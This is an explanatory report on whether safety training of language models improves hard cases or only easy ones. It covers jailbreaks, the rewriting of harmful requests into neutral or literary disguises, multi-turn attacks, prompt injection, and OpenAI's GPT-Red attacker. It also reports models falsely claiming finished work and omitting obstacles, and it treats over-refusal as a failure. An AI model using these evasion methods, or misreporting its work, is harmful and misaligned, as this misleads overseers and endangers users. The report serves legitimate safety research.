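# Do safety training gains hold on the hardest cases or only on easy ones?

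## What counts as a hard case and a safety gain

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Safety training is any later training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, tell the truth or resist manipulation. Developers revise it with each generation of models, and newer models mostly do better on the developers' own tests. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of trick prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

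A figure like that is an average, so it does not show whether the remaining 8.5% resemble the requests the model has newly learned to refuse or are a harder kind that training has barely affected. A hard case is an input that a model is likely to handle unsafely or dishonestly, and the hard tail is the small share of inputs on which its failure rate is highest. The tail may matter more than its size suggests, because a person set on causing harm will look for the inputs that work. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI claims gains for Astra on the hard tail too, including in severe scenarios where the danger emerges from the context and no single request makes it explicit. Checking such a claim requires deciding what to measure and what makes a case hard.

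Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests at release. Two recent examples are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Both cards are developers' detailed accounts of their own products, and Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house.

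### The training methods

In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give responses that the second scores highly. Training on written rules replaces many of those human comparisons with judgments by an AI model that checks responses against stated principles. Anthropic trains Claude towards a document of this kind, which it calls a constitution. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about the text of a safety policy before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) builds on that method but judges the output instead of the request, rewarding answers for being both safe and useful. In training against automated attackers, one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave, and the other is trained to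 resist them.

### Refusal, honesty and robustness

Refusal means declining to give help that would enable harm, either by turning a request down or by leaving out the dangerous part. Developers test refusal by sending a model harmful requests and counting the replies that break their content policy. They also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model could score perfectly on the harmful ones by refusing everything. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. A drop in harmful answers is a clear gain only if it doesn't come with more over-refusal. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

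AI products usually include safeguards beyond the model. OpenAI, for example, adds classifiers that screen for misuse and later detection of abusive accounts. These layers can make a product safer while the model stays the same, and they can also hide a weakness in the model. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, with its biological classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), this variant rarely refused on a benchmark about evading biological screening, although every variant with full production safeguards refused the task. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Safety training changes the model itself, so the most informative tests of whether it works on hard cases leave out the other layers, as OpenAI's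 main refusal and jailbreak tests do.

A model is honest if it does not assert what its own information shows to be false or conceal what the user needs to know, such as that a task failed. An honest model can still be wrong. OpenAI tests honesty with coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports about the work, such as a claim to have run a check that never ran. Another test sets a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and records whether the model's final message discloses this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often. Factual questions are harder to score because a model may decline to answer. On questions it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor and gave more correct and more incorrect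 answers. Whether that is progress depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized relative to abstentions.

Robustness is how well a model's trained behaviour withstands deliberate attempts to break it. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the agent from its user's task.

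Tests of robustness differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. A static attack stays the same whatever the model replies, while an adaptive attack changes in response. For its static jailbreak test, OpenAI collected prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from a held-out attacker, meaning one whose attacks were not used in training, so that the score would reflect more than familiarity with known tricks. Its adaptive test uses attackers that probe the model over several turns and adjust their approach. The score on this test depends on the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, or the amount of time or computing, allowed to the attacker. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

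The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, that produce the unwanted behaviour. The rate can differ greatly depending on which of the two is counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates generally count the attacker's goals rather than individual attacks, so a goal can count as a success even if only one of hundreds of tries worked. The paper re-examines an earlier study that reported a rate of 0.89 for one attack method and 0.31 for another on the same model. The higher figure came from picking the best of 392 responses for each prompt, the lower one from a single response. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which method is stronger, and comparing two models across system cards can mislead in the same way.

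Refusal, honesty and robustness also don't necessarily improve together. Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, and it is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But Anthropic also found it more willing to assert things it knows to be false when an operator asks for this in standing instructions and the harm seems low. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes similarly mixed results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusal boundary for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance decline.

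### AI judges

Tests of this size produce too many responses for people to read, so developers and researchers rely on AI judges. These are models that read a request and a response and decide whether the response broke the rules. Early jailbreak studies often just searched the response for stock refusal phrases. This method is cruder because it counts a rambling response as a successful attack if it contains none of those phrases.

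*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human verdicts. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. On 400 responses that included refusals, its verdicts matched people's 92.3% of the time, and it reported a successful attack in 5.8% of the cases that people had marked as failures. A second set of 330 responses left out refusals and kept answers with real content, where success is more ambiguous. On this set, JailbreakBench, a judge that gives one overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7%, meaning people disagreed with about one in three of the successes it reported.

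Such errors distort comparisons in a way that Chouldechova and colleagues set out in a formula. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, for one attempt per goal, the measured rate is then

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose that attacks on two systems each succeed half the time and that a judge classifies 80% of the attempts on each system correctly. If the judge recognises 76% of real successes against the first system and has a false-positive rate of 16%, the measured success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, the measured rate is 60%. The measured rates differ by 14 points although the true rates are equal, and the judge's overall accuracy does not reveal the error because it is the same for both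 systems.

On easy cases, where real failures can be very rare, the formula's second term dominates. With a true failure rate of 0.2% and JADES's false-positive rate of 5.8%, the measured rate would be about 6%, nearly all of it judge error. Judges probably make fewer such mistakes on plain requests than on attacks, but the smaller the true rate, the less reliable a measured improvement is. Hard cases are difficult to measure for a different reason, because the responses themselves are ambiguous.

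Some checks support the AI judges' results. Yuan and colleagues had three to five human reviewers assess each pair in a sample of paired responses, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of responses from the GPT-5 reasoning model as safe, against 85% for the older o3, the same order the AI judges had found. In another case, grader errors did affect the results. When the fast version of GPT-5.2 scored below its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and traced some of the apparent failures to the grader.

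### Four definitions of difficulty

A hard case, as used here, is one that is hard for the model. Difficulty can also be measured by how many attempts, or how much time or computing, an attacker needs to obtain the unwanted behaviour, but that measure runs in the opposite direction. The model guards against a harmful goal well if the goal takes a thousand attempts, and badly if it succeeds on the first plain request. Some confusion arises because effort describes the goal and not the finished attack. Wording that reliably works is a hard input for the model, however long the attacker took to find it.

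Developers more often define difficulty by the failures of earlier models. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are a set of challenging conversations based on real use, built around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For GPT-5.2, it removed examples from an existing jailbreak test that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This definition is easy to apply and reflects what models get wrong. But it ties difficulty to particular models, so a case may enter the test because of a quirk that the next model does not share.

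A third option is to have people read the inputs and decide which ones are dangerous, or which ones a careful person would find difficult to answer well. These judgements do not depend on how any model has performed, but they are slow to collect, and people may misjudge what confuses a model.

A case can also be hard because the harm is subtle or indirect. In OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, the model typically has to recognise the user's intent from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance. OpenAI's o3 refused the more bluntly worded request and fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem. The researchers call such requests dual-use because the user's purpose is unclear and the answer could serve a legitimate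 or a harmful one.

These definitions often pick out different cases. The engineering-style request is subtle, and o3 failed on it, but it required no attack and might not have alarmed a human reader. The blunt request would look worse to most people but was easier for the model. A test built from earlier failures may leave out a request for help with a grave crime, even if everyone considers it dangerous, because every model has refused it for years.

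The sharpest disagreement is over prompts that models often answer and that turn out to be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a widely used comparison of jailbreaks. Without any jailbreak, the models had answered between 31% and 52% of them, and more than 80% in some categories. If hard cases are those models failed on before, these categories are very hard. But one of the prompts on adult content only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activity, the researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. A model that learned to refuse all these prompts would show a large gain on hard cases, but part of that gain would be over-refusal.

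### An average that hides the tail

Suppose that 90% of a model's relevant traffic is easy, 9% is middling and 1% is hard, and that the model fails on 2% of the easy cases, 20% of the middling ones and 80% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 80% = 4.4%, well below its 80% failure rate on hard cases. Two possible successors improve on this model in different ways.

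| Difficulty | Share of traffic | Older model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Middling | 9% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Hard | 1% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | 100% | 4.4% | 1.88% | 2.2% |

Model A has the better average, but it has not improved on hard cases. In a million requests it fails 18,800 times, against 22,000 for Model B and 44,000 for the older model. Model A's failures include 8,000 on hard cases, as many as the older model's, while Model B's include 4,000. Hard cases made up 18% of the older model's failures and make up 43% of Model A's. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would choose Model A, but whether that is the right choice depends on how much worse a failure on a hard case is than one on an easy case. The failure rates don't measure this, since they count a minor lapse and a dangerous one equally. For this reason,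 Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe answers on a separate four-level scale of harmfulness.

Let *f*₁(*d*) and *f*₂(*d*) be the failure rates of a model and its successor on inputs of difficulty *d*, measured the same way for both. The question is how the change from *f*₁(*d*) to *f*₂(*d*) varies with *d*. For Model B, the ratio *f*₂/*f*₁ is 0.5 at every difficulty. For Model A, it rises from 0.1 on easy cases to 0.5 on medium ones and 1 on hard ones, where the failure rate is unchanged.

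There are three main answers. The most pessimistic is that safety training removes failures on inputs that resemble its examples and leaves the hardest cases roughly as they were. Others hold that training against strong attacks does improve the hard cases, because the attacker keeps supplying inputs on which the current model still fails. A third view is that gains depend on which kinds of harm or attack developers have worked on, so hard cases of those kinds improve while easier cases of other kinds may not.

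## The view that gains stop at easy cases

On the most pessimistic of the three views, safety training teaches a model what harmful requests usually look like. Most requests in the standard training and test sets state their harm openly, so a model can tell them from harmless ones by their charged words and familiar phrasings. A model that relies on these cues will refuse more such requests as training goes on, and its average score will improve, but it will still help someone who asks for the same thing in words that lack the cues. This would explain the example from Yuan and colleagues, in which o3 refused the blunt pyrotechnics request but answered the engineering-style one.

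### Mismatched generalization

The usual account of the mechanism comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which attributes jailbreaks to two faults in the way developers train models. The first is a conflict of objectives. A model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the two against each other. The second, called mismatched generalization, arises because safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining, from which a model picks up many languages, formats and styles. The model can therefore follow instructions in unusual inputs on which it never learned to refuse.

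To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests based on ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. The researchers then tried 28 jailbreaks on each request, and for every request, at least one jailbreak worked on each model.

One jailbreak encoded the request so that people could not read it at a glance. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand it and gave harmful help in only 3% of cases. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful help in 34%, even though OpenAI had reported that it responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem, because each new capability can let a model handle inputs that its safety training did not cover. GPT-4 did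 better against a popular role-play jailbreak, which worked on 75% of the requests, compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak in the study, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, but other jailbreaks still worked on it. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to react to the format more than to the harm.

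The models in this study are long obsolete, but researchers still use its explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it as overfitting: a model learns the patterns in a limited set of safety examples and fails on attacks that don't fit them. The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the safety training of GPT-4 or Claude. They looked at the inputs on which the models failed and inferred what the training had left out.

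### Rewriting requests to remove the cues

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), from the data-labelling company Labelbox, tests the surface-cue argument more directly. It examines AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers widely use to test refusal. Both rely heavily on phrases such as "without getting caught", which a real criminal would have little reason to type. AdvBench is also very repetitive. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of its 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample of school maths problems. A model that refuses one request in a cluster of near-copies will probably refuse the rest, which raises its score without showing that it would refuse anything different.

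Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicate requests and had GPT-5.1 rewrite the rest. It replaced charged words with neutral ones and moved real people and institutions into invented settings, but was told to keep the harmful aim and all relevant details. They sent both versions of the requests to ten models. GPT-5.1 also judged the responses, and a rewritten request counted as a success only if GPT-5.1 rated the response both unsafe and usable in the real world.

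On average, 3.86% of the original AdvBench requests succeeded, compared with 87.54% after a single rewrite. For HarmBench, the success rate was 10.55% before rewriting and 79.10% after it. The researchers also tried a third set, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the method, and there the rate climbed from 3.54% to 88.06%. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to none of the original AdvBench requests and to 81% of the rewritten ones. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 revise its failed attempts a few times, the success rate reached at least 90% for every model on every set.

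These effects are very large, but they can't be attributed to the trigger words alone. The rewriting changed both the wording and the setting, and a model may respond differently to a request about a game world even if every charged word remains. Some rewritten requests may also have become less harmful, so answering them would not be a failure. Golchin and Wetter tried to rule this out by having the judge compare each response with the original harmful aim. But the same model did the rewriting and the judging, so it may have been biased toward judging that its own versions kept that aim.

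The result also does not show whether safety training has made models safer. In the notation of the previous section, it compares *f*(*d*) for the same model at two difficulties, while the pessimistic view is about the change from *f*₁(*d*) to *f*₂(*d*) when a new model replaces an old one. A model that fails on 88% of rewritten requests may have replaced one that failed on 99% or one that failed on 70%. Golchin and Wetter tested models of different ages, and the newer ones did not do clearly better. On AdvBench, Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025 failed on 83% of the rewritten requests, about as often as GPT-4o from 2024. But the two models come from different companies, so this is weak evidence about what either company's training has achieved.

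*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with a similar design and the same limitation. The researchers took harmful requests from AILuminate, an industry test set, and used a model to disguise them as exercises in literary or scholarly interpretation. They sent each one to 31 models as a single message, with no follow-up. Across all models, 3.84% of the original requests and 55.14% of the restyled ones produced unsafe responses. The rates for the five styles ranged from 37% to 65%, and the gap appeared across the categories of harm. A panel of three AI judges had instructions to mark uncertain cases as unsafe. That probably widened the gap, because a long interpretation of a disguised text leaves more room for doubt than a plain refusal.

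Failure rates also varied widely around the average. On restyled requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 9.2% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash failed 81.0% of the time. Sonnet's low rate would be hard to explain if current training could only teach models to recognise surface cues. Anthropic may have found a way to make refusal depend on the aim of a request, or it may have trained Sonnet on similar disguises. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would give reason to expect low failure rates on disguises that nobody has tried yet.

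### Harder reasoning and longer conversations

Both rewriting studies divide requests into plain and disguised. *Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a test from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, uses a finer scale. It sorts 15 kinds of prompt into three levels by how much reasoning a model needs to recognize the harmful aim. Level 1 consists of 100 AdvBench requests in their original wording. Level 2 adds a light disguise that takes a step or two to see through. Level 3 requires longer chains of inference or specialist knowledge, or combines two light disguises. The prompts are fixed, so every model gets the same ones.

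Five commercial models gave unsafe responses to an average of 0.2% of English prompts at level 1, 5.8% at level 2 and 30.2% at level 3. For six openly available models without extended reasoning, the averages were higher, at 23.8%, 30.6% and 64.4%. The levels reflect the researchers' judgement of complexity, which is only a rough guide to what is hard for a model. For example, multi-turn attacks belong to level 3 but worked relatively poorly. Zhao and colleagues suspect this was because they had pasted each conversation into a single message.

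In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 commercial models, running about 2,000 single-turn prompts and 466 multi-turn attacks on each. The multi-turn attacks were real, adaptive conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of the single-turn prompts and 11.16% of the multi-turn attacks. The rates were 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco sells security products, including defences for AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe that a model's own training is not enough. Academic research supports the direction of Cisco's result, though. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 responded safely to 92% of prompts in standard text tests but to only 54% under established jailbreaks.

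The Cisco figures don't cleanly separate easy cases from hard ones. Many of the single-turn prompts were jailbreaks, and some were difficult. Mild paraphrases succeeded 29% of the time across the 15 models, which fits the surface-cue argument. Three Amazon models failed far more often on single-turn prompts, supposedly the easier test, than on multi-turn attacks (63.6% versus 28.9% for Nova Lite).

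### Comparisons between successive models

*Strata-Sword* and the Cisco study each include some models from the same developer, which allows a closer look at the pessimistic view. The table gives attack success rates for four pairs. For *Strata-Sword*, the easier test is level 1 and the harder test is level 3 in English. For the Cisco study, they are single-turn prompts and multi-turn attacks.

| Earlier and later model | Source | Easier test | Harder test |
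|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat | Zhao and colleagues | 0% → 0% | 35.0% → 48.5% |
| Qwen3-14B and its Oyster version | Zhao and colleagues | 1.0% → 0% | 69.0% → 20.6% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Conley and Chang | 4.7% → 2.7% | 23.5% → 24.7% |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | Conley and Chang | 63.6% → 34.1% | 28.9% → 7.9% |

The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 comes closest to fitting the pessimistic view. Failures on single-turn prompts fell by about two fifths, while failures under multi-turn attack rose slightly. With 466 attacks per model, each multi-turn rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the rise could be chance, but a fall as steep as the single-turn one would probably have been detectable. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 under multi-turn attack, failing 16.2% of the time against 11.2%, a difference near the edge of what chance could produce.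 The true margins of error are wider than the number of attacks implies, because Cisco ran fewer than 100 conversations per model and counted several attacks in each.

GPT-5-chat also did worse than GPT-4o on the hardest English prompts, although it was released a year later. In Chinese, their failure rates were about the same, at 28% and 30%. But o1-preview, which OpenAI released between them, failed on only 9% of the English prompts and 7% of the Chinese ones. Unlike GPT-5-chat, it reasons at length before it answers. Cisco found a similar effect in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, whose failure rate under multi-turn attack was 88% with reasoning off and 43% with it on. Reasoning may help a model work out what a disguised request is for. If so, the level 3 failure rates of OpenAI's models depend at least as much on whether a model reasons as on when it was trained.

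The Oyster comparison is the cleanest of the four because it shows one model before and after additional safety training. Failures at level 3 fell from 69.0% to 20.6%, so the training did help on hard cases. The proportional drop was larger at level 2, where failures fell from 13.1% to 2.0%, leaving about 15% of the original rate compared with 30% at level 3. The Alibaba group that created *Strata-Sword* also developed Oyster, so the training may have suited this test. Amazon's models improved on both of Cisco's tests, and by a larger proportion under multi-turn attack. Neither result fits the claim that safety training leaves the hardest cases unchanged.

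Zhao and colleagues themselves read their results as a sign that safety improves over time, mainly because recent open models did much better than early ones such as Vicuna and Mistral. Conley and Chang describe their study as a snapshot and do not claim to measure progress. All of these studies predate GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot test OpenAI's claim that its latest gains extend to the hardest cases.

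### The precedent in image classifiers

The comparison before and after training is much clearer in older research on image classifiers. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel it. In adversarial training, developers create such altered images while the classifier is learning and train it to label them correctly. This made classifiers more robust on average, but robustness improved far more for some kinds of image than for others.

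Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured the effect of adversarial training separately for each class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. Before the training, the classifier got every attacked image wrong. Afterwards, its error rate under attack was 34.3% for cars and 40.8% for ships, but 66.4% for dogs and 82.7% for cats. Dogs and cats had been the hardest classes even without an attack. Adversarial training also raised the error rate on unaltered photographs, most of all for the hard classes. It rose from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats.

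Xu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of two classes. The points in each class are normally distributed around centres at −θ and +θ, where every coordinate of θ equals η. The harder class is more spread out, with a standard deviation *K* times that of the easier one. Even without an attack, the straight boundary that minimizes total error misclassifies more of the harder class. If an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to ε, minimizing the error under attack is equivalent to solving the original problem with the centres closer together, with each coordinate η − ε from zero instead of η.

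As the centres approach each other, the best boundary moves towards the harder class. Compared with ordinary training, the error rate on unaltered points falls for the easier class and rises for the harder one:

error(robust, easy) < error(ordinary, easy)

error(robust, hard) > error(ordinary, hard)

This happens even though the two classes are equally common and the training objective weights them equally. Minimizing total error is enough to produce it, because the change prevents more errors in the compact class than it adds in the other.

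Later work suggests the pattern is widespread. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that normally trained classifiers already had gaps between classes and that adversarial training tended to widen them. It also warned that an attacker could target the weakest class. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 robust classifiers. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of those trained on CIFAR-10, and classifiers that were more robust overall tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes.

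Changes to training can narrow the gap, however. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have very few examples. After standard adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 26.28% overall and 13.19% on the rare classes. Their method attacks the classifier at intervals during training, records which classes fail and what the classifier mistakes them for, and puts more weight on those errors. It raised accuracy to 35.31% overall and 27.93% on the rare classes, which gained the most.

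The analogy with language models is loose. An attack on a classifier causes a mistake, while a jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it already has. Developers of language models also have to find the hard harmful requests before they can give them extra weight, because the requests don't come with class labels. Every image in CIFAR-10 has one, so the researchers could see which classes were weak and direct the training at them.

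## The view that training against strong attacks reaches the hard cases

Developers of language models can make up for the missing labels by building an automated attacker to search for a model's weak spots. Those who hold the second view think this search determines whether safety improves on the hardest cases. They see the disguised requests that defeat so many models as simply inputs that safety training has not yet covered, and they think results on the hardest cases stay flat only if training never includes such requests.

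The argument rests on a difference in what the two kinds of training minimize. Ordinary safety training takes a fixed collection of requests *x* and adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce its average loss *L*, a number that is high when the model responds badly:

minimize over θ: average of *L*(θ, *x*)

Training against an attacker *a*, which turns each starting request into an attack *a*(*x*), adds a search for the worst case:

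minimize over θ: (maximum over *a*: average of *L*(θ, *a*(*x*)))

When the set of training requests is fixed, the model soon handles most of them safely and learns little more from them. An attacker rewarded for each failure has a reason to drop those requests and look for others that still cause failures. In the first section's example, hard cases made up only 1% of the older model's traffic, but an attacker would focus almost entirely on them until the model improved and other inputs became more rewarding. In principle, this should narrow the gap in failure rates between easy and hard cases.

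Adversarial training of image classifiers widened the performance gap between easy classes, such as cars, and hard ones, such as cats. But the attacker in those experiments could only alter the images it was given, so it could not attack more cats. An attacker that writes its own text can focus on hard cases, although it may settle on one trick that works, and the model may then learn to block only that trick. Whether training against strong attacks reaches the hard cases therefore depends on how widely the attacker searches.

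### How GPT-Red works

The most developed public example is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports using compute on the scale of some of the company's largest post-training runs.

GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defender models through self-play, a form of trial-and-error training in which opposing models improve by competing. Each round began with a simulated task for the defender. It also had rules defining a successful attack and what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a software tool. GPT-Red inserted instructions meant to divert the defender, observed the response and tried again. It earned a reward for causing a valid failure, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. As the defenders improved,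 GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

Because the defender must complete its task, it can't win by simply ignoring all its email, which would make it immune to malicious messages but useless as an assistant. It has to work out which instructions to follow.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier, weaker attackers of the same kind for each main model since GPT-5.3.

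To measure GPT-Red's strength, OpenAI rebuilt a published prompt-injection contest and had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios not used in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%, so in at least 71% of the scenarios the testers missed an attack that worked. This suggests that human testing alone would leave many of the hard cases out of the training data. It does not show that training made any model safer, because GPT-5.1 came before the models trained against such attacks. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts on either side, so part of GPT-Red's lead may come from making more attempts. Attacks found that way would still be just as useful as training examples.

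GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order.

The evidence on defence comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's hardest benchmark of this kind uses direct prompt injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on it one sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had also discovered a new class of direct injection, which worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

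A sixfold reduction on a benchmark chosen for its difficulty is hard to reconcile with the claim that training does not improve results on the hardest cases. OpenAI's most striking figure is weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections in new test scenarios, but its training had also included attacks from GPT-Red. The model could have achieved this score by learning to disregard instructions from the wrong source, or by learning to recognise how GPT-Red writes.

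### Tests with unfamiliar attackers

Testing against a held-out attacker helps separate those two explanations. An automated attacker tends to repeat certain phrasings and strategies, and a model trained against it may learn to recognize them. If the model also resists an attacker that supplied none of its training data, it has probably learned something more general. How much more general depends on how different the two attackers are, since two built from the same model may share many phrasings and strategies.

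OpenAI used held-out attackers in two of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The first was the static jailbreak test, in which a held-out attacker wrote half the prompts in each category. OpenAI published only the combined scores, but these limit what the results for the held-out half could be. If all of Astra's failures fell in that half, its failure rate there would be twice the combined rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the held-out half would be lowest if as many of its failures as possible fell in the other half.

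| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, all prompts | Astra, all prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, held-out half | Astra, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% | 2.7% | at least 88.4% | at most 5.4% |
| Biology, severe | 89.7% | 1.8% | at least 79.4% | at most 3.6% |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% | 5.3% | at least 56.8% | at most 10.6% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 1.7% | at least 3.4% | at most 3.4% |
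| Cyberattacks | 41.0% | 8.5% | no lower limit | at most 17.0% |

Astra must have done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol against the held-out attacker on the biology and moderate-violence prompts, no matter how the failures were divided. The combined figures don't guarantee the same for severe violence and cyberattacks, but the failures would have to be split very unevenly for Astra to have made no progress there.

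The proportional gain was smallest for cyberattacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed least often. If training helped only with easy cases, we would expect the gain to be largest there. But the attackers had aimed these prompts at earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected for this reason. A new model with different but no fewer weaknesses would also do better on such prompts. This seems unlikely to account for a fall from 94% to under 3%, but it probably makes the improvement look larger than it would on new attacks.

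The timing of the gains supports the view that training has to include the hard cases. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's prompt injections, yet the model refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says its misuse work for GPT-5.6 strengthened the safeguards around the model, and that for Astra it did more work on the model itself. Refusals of these jailbreaks rose sharply only with Astra. The results also show a limit of the method, since training against one kind of strong attack seems to have done little to improve resistance to another.

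The second was the adaptive test over several turns, with attackers from OpenAI's internal red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find faults). OpenAI graded each response by whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request, and scored the model on its worst result over *n* attempts.

OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in this test and calls the result promising evidence that robustness generalizes. It says the attackers were held out and "quite different" from those used in training, but doesn't explain how they differed. This test still suits the question better than the static one, because its attacks were not old prompts that had beaten old models. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

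OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection show even larger gains, but against more familiar attacks. For indirect injections, which are hidden in outside material, the average rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% on direct injections, a test where new models now score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra's training continued the GPT-Red approach and these are GPT-Red's own automated tests, so the scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attackers than the multi-turn results are. Some attacks still succeeded on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

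OpenAI also tested dots, a product launched in late September 2026 in which Astra works continuously as an agent and reads incoming messages. In 100 simulated runs, dots received 16,600 malicious emails written by an internal version of GPT-Red, mixed with twice as many harmless ones. None of the attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email in response to the agent's behaviour. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such sequences, and none succeeded. With only 100 sequences, the true success rate per sequence could still be as high as about 3%.

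Human testers were more successful, finding weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed the agent's confirmation rules in response, but released the product with some known vulnerabilities. Exploiting these typically required a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and the testers often struggled to reproduce them. The remaining attacks therefore appear difficult to carry out, but people could still find some after extensive automated testing.

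### A controlled test on small models

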